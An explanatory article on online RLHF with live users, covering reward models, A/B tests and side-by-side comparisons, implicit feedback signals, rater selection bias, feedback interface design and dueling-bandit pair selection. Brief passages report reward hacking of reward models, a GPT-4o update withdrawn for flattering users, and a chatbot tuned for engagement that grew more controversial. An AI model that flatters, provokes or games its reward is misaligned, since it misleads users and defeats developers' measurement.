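# Online RLHF with A/B testing: collecting preferences from live users and designing the experiments

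## What online RLHF and A/B testing are, and how they meet

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses, making the kinds of response they prefer more likely. In online RLHF, people keep judging responses from recent versions of the model as training continues. The judges may be paid annotators or the users of a live product. With users, a company can also run an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to different versions of a product and compares the outcomes. A company that tests two versions of its model this way can learn which one to release, and it can also train the next version on what those users did.

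### From one choice to a changed model

RLHF starts with a prompt, such as a request for a short apology to a customer. The model writes two responses, and a person reads both and picks one. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and the two responses are samples from it. The person picks a response instead of rating each out of ten because people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow* that people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer.

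Human choices are slow and costly to collect, and training needs a great many judgements. Most systems therefore use the choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the scores of two responses into the probability that a person will choose the first:

P(Y1 chosen) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

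Suppose the reward model gives the first apology 1.5 and the second 0.5. Then exp(1.5) is about 4.48, exp(0.5) is about 1.65, and the predicted chance that a person picks the first is 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the person picks the first apology, the correction is small, in proportion to the 27% probability the model gave the second. If the person picks the second, the correction is in the opposite direction and nearly three times as large. The formula simplifies preferences by ranking all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Dong and colleagues defend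 it only as a useful approximation.

In the last step the policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. In the method of Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, the strength of each push is the predicted chance of winning minus one half. The first apology gets +0.23 and the second −0.23. Nobody has to read the responses at this stage, which is what makes the method affordable. It is also the weak point, because any error in the reward model becomes a way to score well without writing well. The usual protection is a penalty for drifting. In the standard form, training maximises

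E[r(x, y)] − η · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the first term is the average reward, KL measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π₀, and η sets the price of moving. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses and needs no separate reward model.

### Why a fixed set of feedback goes stale

Ways of running RLHF differ in which version of the model writes the responses that people judge. Asghari and colleagues compare several. In offline RLHF, the starting model writes every response, and the team collects all the choices before fitting the reward model once and then optimising the policy. In periodic RLHF, the team stops after a set number of choices (25,600 in these experiments) and trains a new policy, which writes the responses for the next round. In fully online RLHF, the team updates both the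 reward model and the policy slightly after every batch (64 choices in these experiments), and the updated policy writes the next batch of responses. Online RLHF in the broad sense covers both periodic and fully online RLHF, and papers that use the word "online" often mean periodic.

With a fixed dataset, the reward model learns from choices between the starting model's responses. As training changes the policy, it writes other kinds of responses that the dataset hardly contains, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Dong and colleagues point to a training run in which the trained policy gave its responses, on average, more than exp(25) times the probability that the starting model gave them, a factor of about 72 billion. The factor can be this large because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time.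 Over a 200-token response, an increase of about 13% per token is enough.

That run comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes the AI company Anthropic's early preference training. The paper also reports one of the few controlled tests of fresh against old feedback with real people. The team trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the earliest model. They trained a second on the same number, drawn equally from that early data, from a stage that used a reward model to pick the best of several samples, and from models already trained with RLHF. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The result favours refreshing the data, but Bai and colleagues note that their crowdworkers probably got better as the project went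 on, so the later data may have been better judged as well as newer.

Asghari and colleagues report a larger gain. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The choices in these experiments came from a simulator, a large reward model trained on real human feedback. The best method also selected pairs by how informative the choice between them would be, so the freshness of the data alone does not explain the tenfold reduction.

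*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how fresh the data must be by varying the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the starting model scored 47.4%, and DPO on responses written in advance reached 53.7%. Refreshing every 100 steps gave 58.9%, about the same as the 58.7% from refreshing at every step. On a test of general instructions, the offline version won 53.2% of comparisons, compared with 81.6% when refreshing every ten steps and 83.1% when refreshing at every step. In both tests, periodic refreshing gave most or all of the gain. The rewards came from an automatic checker or a fixed reward model, however, so the experiment measured the effect of stale responses but not of stale human judgements, which a team with live users also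 has to worry about.

On-policy data is feedback on responses from the same version of the model that is now being updated. Practitioners use the term more loosely. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, counts feedback on any model of the current family. On-policy data may not always be the best choice. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports cases in which a model gained more from other models' responses than from its own, and concludes that the mismatch between old data and new model is not the only factor in success, and perhaps not the main one. The diversity and quality of the responses also matter, so fresh feedback on pairs of near-identical answers may teach a model less than older feedback on pairs that really differ.

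### Two things called a comparison

Training on fresh feedback does not guarantee that the new version serves its users better. The usual way to find out is an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to group A, which keeps the existing version, or group B, which gets the new one. Most people never notice, according to *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research*, a medical paper that takes the technology industry as a model. Because assignment is random, the groups differ systematically only in the version they get, so any gap larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the version. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, trace the method to the same statistical roots as the clinical trial and report over 20,000 experiments a year at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft. Companies test so much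 because most promising ideas fail. About two thirds did not improve the measure they were meant to improve, and in well-tuned products such as search engines 80 to 90% failed.

When the test compares language models, each group is called an arm and receives one model variant. A variant includes the model's weights, its settings and its system prompt (the standing instructions the company puts before every conversation). If a team changes both the weights and the system prompt, the test measures their combined effect.

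Confusingly, people also say "A/B test" when one user sees two responses and picks one. Google, for instance, occasionally shows users of AI Studio, its site for developers, two responses to their prompt and asks which they prefer. This side-by-side comparison measures something different from an A/B test. Suppose a programmer asks for a function. In a side-by-side comparison, the programmer picks whichever version looks better in half a minute of reading. In an A/B test, the same programmer works with one variant for two weeks and never sees the other, and the company measures how often the code stays in the file and whether the programmer comes back. A confident, tidy answer with a hidden bug may be preferred side by side but do worse in the A/B test. The great advantage of the side-by-side comparison is that both responses answer the same prompt from the same person, so differences between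 people and tasks largely cancel, and each click bears directly on the two responses. In an A/B test, variation between users makes the effect harder to detect.

Either kind of comparison can be used to measure models, to collect training data, or both. If both responses come from the same model, a user's choice can help train a reward model but can't show which variant is better. If a company tests two frozen variants, releases the better one and never trains on the logs, it has used the comparison only for measurement. Lambert notes that some products train on users' choices while others use them only to evaluate models, and a user who clicks cannot tell which. Bai and colleagues often deployed several models to their crowdworkers at the same time, used the choices to monitor progress, and added the same choices to the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025),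 Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on the heart emojis that users had left on chatbot messages and used it to train new variants. They then assigned users at random to three variants to see whether hearts became more common.

The two uses have conflicting requirements. Measurement needs variants that stay the same throughout the test and responses typical of what users will get after release. Collection works best when the model updates as soon as feedback arrives and users see pairs of responses chosen to be informative for training. If the model in one arm is updated halfway through the test, that arm's result becomes an average over two models, and neither may be the one being released. A subtler problem appears when the same click is both the training signal and the test's main measure. The test then shows that training increased clicks, which is not yet evidence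 that users are better off. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked good in its A/B tests, but the company withdrew it within days because the model flattered people.

### Annotators and users

Annotators are paid to judge responses under instructions someone else wrote, and there may be only a few of them. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. They were experienced and based in the US, but Bai and colleagues found that they agreed with the company's own researchers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They were not expected to check facts closely, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. This was not carelessness, because a crowdworker who invents a question just to rate the answer has no use for the link.

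Users bring their own prompts, know what they meant, and often find out later whether the answer held up, but they have no reason to report it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, argue that annotators' judgements are static and lack context, while real needs shift within a conversation. They used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% were further attempts at the same request with some feedback in them, and 1.25% were praise. The first figure is generous because it includes any added clarification as feedback. Even so, a team can expect dissatisfied users to rephrase their requests and satisfied users mostly to move on without comment.

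Users also want different things from a conversation, and some want to make the model misbehave. Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website in 2022, and Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, classed around 30% of the participants as adversarial or toxic. About 31% of users gave a thumbs up or down at least once. When crowdworkers reviewed bot messages that users had flagged as nonsensical, they judged 53% of them to be good. The crowdworkers may be wrong, since they had not asked the questions, but a team that trains on such flags should know that an independent reader would reject about half of them.

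Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a newsletter post from the time of ChatGPT's launch, described a trade-off that still holds. Feedback from people paid to comment is better than signals from ordinary use, but there is less of it. In an extreme case reported by Han and colleagues, users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, but the product was large enough to make even that useful.

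### History: 2022 to 2024

Most of today's practice took shape in three years. In Anthropic's project, crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. For about five weeks, the team retrained its reward models and policies roughly every week and had the same workforce chat with the new policies. This added 22,000 comparisons to about 96,000 earlier ones about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues called this periodic process "iterated online" RLHF and noted that each round trained a new model instead of continuing to train the old one. ChatGPT, launched later in 2022, came out of a similar process. According to OpenAI, paid trainers ranked alternative responses, a reward model learned from the rankings, and the team went through several iterations.

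Meta applied the same idea at a larger scale. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two model variants, and marked how much better the chosen one was. Annotations arrived in weekly batches and came to over a million comparisons, which the team used to train five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The team gathered new preferences before each round of tuning because, according to the report, a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly unless it is trained on the newest model's responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, in which the team trained the reward model on all the preference data but used only the latest batches to train the policy with DPO.

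*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) opened the chatbot to adults in the United States because crowdworkers' data might not reflect what real users care about. The team promised a model that would keep learning, but noted in a footnote that it would learn in large successive batches, not online. The retrained model came out the following year, and evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses good, against 85.3% for the original. Learning from the public worked, though slowly, once the team had found ways to filter out people who were trying to corrupt the model. Since then, the process has mostly become faster. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it produces a new version of its coding model from real user interactions every five hours.

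### The whole loop

A programme that trains on live users and tests on them goes round like this:

1. The team decides which actions of users count as feedback, and which responses or pairs of responses to show them.
2. The current model answers real prompts. The product records each prompt, the response, the exact variant that wrote it and what the user did next.
3. The team adds this feedback to what it already has, refits the reward model and updates the policy. The result is a candidate, which first has to pass tests that involve no users.
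4. Somebody with the authority to say no decides whether the candidate may go in front of users at all, given what they have agreed to and what could go wrong.
5. Software assigns users at random to the current variant or the candidate. Before the first user arrives, the team fixes the main measure, the guardrail metrics (measures that must not get worse), the number of users and the rule for stopping.
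6. The team compares the arms, looks for reasons to distrust the answer, and releases the candidate, sends it back or drops it. It may keep a small group of users, a holdout, on the older version for months, to catch effects that a short test misses.
7. The released variant starts answering prompts, and the next round of feedback is about its responses.

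## Which signals to collect from users

Some users give explicit feedback on a response by choosing between two versions or clicking thumbs up or down. Most don't, and a team that wants to learn from them has to infer their judgement from their behaviour. This implicit feedback is more plentiful than explicit feedback but more ambiguous, so a team will usually want some of each.

### Judgements users give on purpose

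A side-by-side choice measures which of two responses a person prefers for a prompt they wrote. It arrives within seconds or minutes, and the company controls how often, because users choose only when the product shows them two responses. The responses may be too similar for the choice to be informative, as in a pair Lambert reproduces from an early ChatGPT test, where either click would have been mostly noise. When the responses do differ, people may react to the wrong difference, such as length, formatting or the opening words. They may also favour the response that agrees with them. Lambert asks whether someone other than the prompt's writer should judge, which a team can arrange with annotators but not with live users.

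A thumbs up or down rates a single response, usually soon after the user reads it, and few responses get one. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users of an AI tool that comments on research papers, described in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), upvoted 1.5% of its comments and downvoted 1.0%. A thumbs down alone doesn't show what the user objected to. A language model sorted the 283 downvoted comments by likely reason and classed 71% as false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail. It attributed another 6% to errors in reading the uploaded file, which training on thumbs would not fix.

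Emoji reactions arrive just as quickly but express something narrower. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often left one to end a conversation warmly. A heart may therefore reflect the kind of conversation as much as the quality of the response.

### Judgements read from behaviour

Regenerating and copying a response both happen within minutes and require no extra work from the user. Their frequency depends on the product, so a team should measure it before planning to use these signals. Regenerating suggests that the first response was not good enough, and it produces a second response to the same prompt, which is convenient for training. But people also regenerate to get more options, such as several slogans to choose from. Copying shows that the text had some use, but the user may have pasted it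 into another chatbot to ask what was wrong with it. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a guidebook for product designers, warns more generally that someone who interacts with a piece of content may be trying to dismiss it.

Edits give much better coverage, because users eventually keep or discard every change an AI editor proposes. Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the fraction of its agent's code changes still in the user's files after fixed intervals. The delay makes this more informative than the user's first click on "accept", since bugs have had time to show. But it also makes the rate depend on more than code quality, since users remove good code when requirements change and keep bad code that nobody has reviewed.

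If the user writes again, the tone of that message shows how they felt about the last response. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the tone of follow-up messages in the Google logs. It labeled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, covering about thirteen times as many turns as the thumbs ratings did. Human readers agreed with the label in 75% of a checked sample, after the team had dealt with pasted error messages, which the model tended to mistake for anger. Even a correct label records only the user's perception, since a developer can be annoyed by a right answer they don't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

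Task outcomes show whether the work got done, such as whether the tests pass or a colleague accepts the code. They arrive after minutes or weeks, and only for tasks that leave a record. Cursor reports that as conversations with its agents get longer, the share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) that merge falls from 67% to 59%. But agents open so many more pull requests in longer conversations that more of these conversations end in merged code. A team that rewarded the merge rate alone would therefore train the model to attempt less. Buttons that record an outcome can mislead too. In the paper-reviewing tool, users marked 41% of downvoted comments as resolved, against 24% of upvoted ones, probably in some cases just to dismiss the comment.

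The product can record return visits for every user, and they are close to what the company wants, but they take days or weeks to observe. They are also hard to attribute to any one response, because a return follows dozens of responses and depends on the user's deadlines, holidays and other tools. Amplitude's *The eval signal that predicts 3x agent retention*, a vendor's analysis of about 20,000 users of its own agent, found that session quality predicted whether new users would come back but was almost unrelated to retention among established users. A team whose users are mostly established could improve its model substantially and see no change in this signal.

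### Four tests for choosing a signal

Han and colleagues suggest choosing a signal that is plentiful enough, has a clear meaning and correlates with longer-term satisfaction. They also warn that signals not tied to particular responses are hard to model.

At Google's rate of 0.6%, a product with a million responses a day collects 6,000 thumbs ratings. A product with 10,000 responses a day collects only 60, too few to retrain a model often, so it will have to rely on edits, tone or outcomes.

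Two people can test whether a signal has a clear meaning by independently labeling the same sample of cases. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa (κ), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nam and colleagues' two readers reached a κ of 0.72 when labeling the tone of developers' messages. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of OpenAI's study of its users, cites a κ of only 0.13 when people judged whether an interaction had gone well. If people reading the whole conversation can't agree on what a signal means, a reward model can learn little from it.

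Even good signals are usually only weakly linked to longer-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of responses given a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. For a user with an even chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a probability of about 52%. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between a developer's average tone and later return. Neither result shows that better responses cause people to stay, since cheerful people may both leave more hearts and come back more.

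The test teams are most likely to skip is whether the signal depends on the response. Someone having a bad morning writes curt messages whatever the model does. One way to check is to fit two predictors of the signal, one using only the user, the prompt and the time of day, and another that also uses the response. If the second is hardly more accurate, the signal mostly reflects the user's circumstances, and training on it will add noise.

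### What models learned from implicit feedback

An early experiment shows what can happen when a signal is plentiful but meets few other criteria. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot sent to the public in 2022 and early 2023. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a bot message would get the desired reaction. The bot wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original model's, and a language model checked them for bad behaviour.

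| Reaction the classifier predicted | Wins minus losses against the original (points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
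| 5 words or more, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking made the bot more controversial and no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been provoking users into answering. The 20-word signal is more worrying in practice, because it produced the largest lead in crowdworkers' overall preference but also made the bot less friendly. A team looking only at overall preference would have released that version. Requiring a joyful reply gave nearly as large a lead and halved the controversial messages. These effects came from choosing among replies the model would have produced anyway, and training on the same signals could shift its behaviour further.

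Later work studied the feedback in users' replies. Estimates of how much feedback the logs contain depend heavily on how researchers count it. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which 3.89% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contain feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second user messages. They counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as feedback, and they counted messages rather than conversations, so the two rates can't be compared directly. The language model they used to detect feedback automatically found only 36% of what they had marked by hand.

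Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite responses that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or with the complaint in view. They trained a small model, Vicuna-7B, on rewrites of WildChat responses. On short test questions, it scored 6.86 with the complaint-based rewrites and 6.38 with the others. On WildBench, a set of longer and harder real requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaint-based rewrites and 28.0 with the others, compared with 26.0 for the untrained model. Praise was also an unreliable signal. In logs from a site where people test models, much of the praise came from users encouraging a model that had agreed to do something harmful.

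In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame disappointing results on the grading rather than the feedback. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them with or without a simulated user's complaint. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with the complaint and 42.7% without it, while a larger model fixed 95.6% with it and 86.3% without it. With complaints from real logs, the gains were 27 points for the small model and 19 for the larger one. A language-model judge often missed the improvement. In real cases where only the revision that used the complaint solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the larger one. Liu and colleagues also used a language-model judge, so their disappointing scores may partly reflect improvements the judge missed.

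The results on planted errors are convincing, but those on real logs are less so. The automatic check of whether a revision had solved the user's problem agreed only weakly with human readers (κ of 0.24), and a revision written to address a complaint has an obvious advantage on a test of whether it addressed that complaint. The experiments also tested revising an answer, which is easier than training a model to give better answers next time. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) reports an experiment that did train on comments. Casual, user-style comments raised accuracy in mathematics from 27.0% to 32.8%, while careful, reviewer-style comments raised it to 35.3%. A language model wrote both kinds, so the experiment lacked the noise of real users' comments.

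Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 47.9% of real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan is stating their own requirement. Training on every such message will push the model towards guessing at requirements that most users don't have.

### Who bothers to rate

Users who rate a response are not a random sample of those who read it. Suppose 100,000 people use a product and 80% of them are satisfied. One per cent leave a rating, and dissatisfied users are three times as likely to do so as satisfied ones. If a satisfied user rates with probability s, then

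0.8 × s + 0.2 × 3s = 1%

so s is about 0.71%, and dissatisfied users rate at about 2.14%. The 80,000 satisfied users leave 571 thumbs up and the 20,000 dissatisfied users leave 429 thumbs down. The apparent satisfaction rate is 57%, and the true rate is 80%. Ten times as many users would produce the same 57% with a smaller margin of error.

The bias divides the odds of satisfaction by three, from 4:1 to 4:3. Anyone who knew this factor could correct for it, but the counts aren't enough to determine it, because a product that satisfied 57% of its users, all equally willing to rate, would also produce 571 and 429.

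An A/B test removes only part of the problem. If a new variant satisfies 85% of users and the factor stays at three, the apparent rate rises from 57% to 65%. The better variant still wins, but its five-point gain appears as eight points. If the new variant instead satisfies the same 80% but has a warmer tone that encourages happy users to click, so that the factor falls from three to two, the apparent rate rises to 67% with no change in satisfaction. Comparing the share of users who rate in each arm can help detect this.

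The bias can also be in the opposite direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of the ratings users gave Claude's responses in October 2024 were thumbs up. True satisfaction was about 90% if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and about 61% if satisfied users were twice as likely to rate.

Grouping conversations by topic and weighting each topic's ratings by its share of traffic partly corrects the bias when some topics attract more ratings than others, but not when dissatisfied users rate more within every topic, as in the example. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested a more elaborate correction on simulated raters. The raw average was off from the true quality by 25 to 43 points. The corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points when the model started with rough estimates of how readily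 satisfied and dissatisfied users rate, and by 22 to 33 without them. Asking a small random sample of users directly, and working to get most of them to answer, is a more reliable way to learn the factor.

### Designing the request

How a product asks for feedback also affects who answers and what they mean. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied this with the online marketplace eBay, which funded the work and reviewed the manuscript. They first inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Then 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, scored the feedback tools of a smaller set of products against 11 usability criteria. Finally, they built a prototype, and 13 eBay users thought aloud while trying it, each imagining a problem such as an inaccurate or offensive response.

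Eight of the 40 products had no way to give feedback. The others almost always collected negative feedback but much less often positive feedback, and some collected both on the web but only negative feedback on phones. A team that pools those ratings will conclude that phone users are less happy. Preset reasons included jargon such as "overactive refusal". Most products did not explain what would happen to the feedback, and some sent the vote before showing the privacy notice. In the user tests, people disagreed about whether a thumbs up or down applied to the text just generated or to the whole feature. Some who were imagining a serious harm ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it, so finding few harmful responses among those rated thumbs down is poor evidence of safety.

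Frik and colleagues recommend placing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, with a short label, directly below the response. They prefer these to a five-star rating, which one participant said had "too many shades of gray". Clicking a thumb should open an optional form with six to eight plainly worded reasons, "Other" and a comment box. Users should be able to select several reasons, submit the thumb without filling in the form, and undo it within a few seconds. Serious problems need a separate reporting route, and the form should keep its options for bias and harm even if people rarely use them. These are sensible defaults, but the researchers asked all 13 participants to report a problem, so we can't tell from the study how many people would do so without being asked. The researchers also didn't test whether the resulting data trains a better model.

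Asking users to explain their rating is useful if the question is optional, because some will skip the thumbs rating if they also have to give a reason. Helping users word their feedback may also be useful. Sharma and colleagues had 20 people do tasks in ChatGPT and in a version with feedback aids, and the aids led to more frequent and better feedback. Preset reasons can bias the answers, since people tend to report what the list suggests. *Constraining Participation* (2024) criticises ChatGPT's feedback features for steering users towards quick remarks about performance rather than wider social concerns.

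A product can show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every response because they don't interrupt anyone. A side-by-side question makes people read two answers in the middle of their work, so the product should ask it rarely, let people skip it, and choose at random when to ask. If it asks only after long conversations, most of the preferences will come from people with long problems, and in the Google logs, conversations with negative messages lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones.

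Whether to allow ties depends on how similar the responses are. Arena, a public site for comparing models, has a tie button, while Anthropic's early interface forced a choice with an eight-point scale that had no midpoint. Forcing a choice gives a label every time, but when the responses are nearly identical, the label is random and the reward model is still trained on it as a preference. For live users, a tie button seems better, with a separate skip button so that declining to answer isn't recorded as a tie.

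The product should randomise the position of the two responses and log it. Suppose 55% of users pick the left-hand response when they have no real preference. A new model that always appears on the left would then win 55% of comparisons against an identical copy of itself. Randomising brings this back to 50% on average, and the log lets analysts correct for position later. Speed can also affect which response users pick. Lambert notes that users can assume a very fast reply is less intelligent. If one response finishes well before the other, some users will choose based on the wait rather than the content.

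Changing the buttons, their labels or the order of the reasons can change the ratings even when the model stays the same. A team should keep the interface fixed and identical in both arms throughout an A/B test, and not compare thumbs ratings from before and after a redesign.

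## Which pairs of responses to show

A product can ask users for only a few side-by-side comparisons, so each one should give the reward model as much information as possible. For each prompt a user writes, the team chooses which two responses to show.

### Where the two responses come from

The simplest way to make a pair is to sample twice from the current model. Both responses are then on-policy, and the product needs to run only one model. But the responses differ only through the randomness in how the model picks each token, so they often say the same thing. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, makes them more varied. Dong and colleagues note that Meta varied the temperature for Llama 2.

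A team can also take one response from each of two model variants. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's annotators compared models trained on different mixes of data, some stronger at particular skills such as code. They graded each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and the team trained only on pairs with the top two grades. A live user's click has no grade, so a product team has to avoid showing near-ties or offer a tie button.

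Pairing a new model with an old one gives more contrast, but the old model may lose too predictably. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared training on pairs sampled from the current model with training on pairs that had one response from the previous round's model and one from the original model. After three rounds, the win rates were close (92.5% and 91.7%), but responses from the model trained on current pairs scored clearly higher on average.

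The remaining option is to sample many responses and pick two. Dong and colleagues ranked the samples for each prompt with a reward model, paired the best with the worst, and dropped the pair if the two were identical. Other methods pick the pair for which the reward model is least able to predict which response will be preferred.

None of this helps if all the samples take the same view. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 models. In every country, some people preferred answers reflecting traditional values and others preferred answers reflecting secular ones. Four independent samples from a model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. Telling the model to write all four answers at once and make them represent diverse values raised this to 60%.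 Models also learned these preferences better in training from sets written this way than from the responses of 21 different models.

### Near-identical pairs and foregone conclusions

If two responses are almost the same, the click is close to a coin toss. If one is obviously better, the click only confirms what the reward model already predicted. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, express both problems in one formula from the statistics of experimental design. When responses differ in a single feature, it reduces to

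information = (difference between the responses)² × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the first response wins. Suppose the feature is how detailed a response is, and each unit of detail adds one unit of reward. The team doesn't know this weight and wants to estimate it from users' choices.

| Difference in detail | Chance that the more detailed response wins | Information from one choice |
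|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 |

One choice between two responses whose rewards differ by 2.4 gives as much information as about 175 choices at a difference of 0.1, or 20 at a difference of 8. Shen and colleagues compare the last case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

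Real responses differ in many ways at once, and the differences can offset each other. One answer may be thorough and the other quick to read, so a user could prefer either. Pairs that differ greatly but are this evenly matched are the most informative. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. We learn almost nothing from a user's choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." shows which answer the user thinks is right.

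### Dueling bandits and regret

Collecting informative comparisons means showing some users a response worse than the best one available. The dueling bandit problem formalizes this trade-off. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) traces it to a 2009 paper by Yue and colleagues. At each step, a learner picks two options and observes only which one wins. It tries to find the best option while showing inferior ones as little as possible. Bandit papers call the options "arms", which has a different meaning from the arms of an A/B test.

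Regret measures how far the options shown during learning fall short of the best one. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) defines the regret of one comparison as the average of the two options' shortfalls. An option's shortfall is the best option's chance of beating it, minus one half.

Suppose a company has three model variants, and A beats B 55% of the time and C 70% of the time. The shortfalls are 0 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.20 for C. The table compares two ways of allocating 3,000 comparisons.

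| Pair | Regret per comparison | Equal split | Regret | Uneven split | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.025 | 1,000 | 25 | 2,600 | 65 |
| A–C | 0.100 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| B–C | 0.125 | 1,000 | 125 | 200 | 25 |
| Total | | 3,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 110 |

The uneven split cuts regret by more than half. It also makes it easier to tell whether A beats B, which is the hard question, because the standard error of that win rate falls from 1.6 percentage points to 1.0. The 200 comparisons between A and C are still more than enough to rule out C.

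An algorithm doesn't know at the start that C is weak, so it has to learn this from the comparisons. The algorithm in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) keeps an optimistic estimate of every win rate. It picks an option that could still be the best and compares it with the challenger that has the best remaining chance of beating it. As evidence accumulates, weak options stop appearing. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds about as much regret as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

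Most of the comparisons go to near-ties. By Komiyama and colleagues' formula, a good algorithm running for 3,000 comparisons needs roughly 1,600 to rule out B but only about 100 to rule out C. The formula is exact only for very long runs, but the ratio of 16 to 1 is a useful guide. Once the algorithm has settled on A, it shows A against itself, which adds no regret but provides no new information, so a real product would stop collecting comparisons at that point.

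An alternative to averaging the shortfalls is weak regret, which is zero whenever either option shown is the best (Chen and Frazier, 2017, *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*). *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) defines it as the smaller of the two shortfalls, which gives a total of 50 units for the equal split and 10 for the uneven split. Weak regret suits a product whose users can recognise and choose the better response, losing only some reading time. The average is safer when users may choose the worse response without noticing, as with code that contains a hidden bug.

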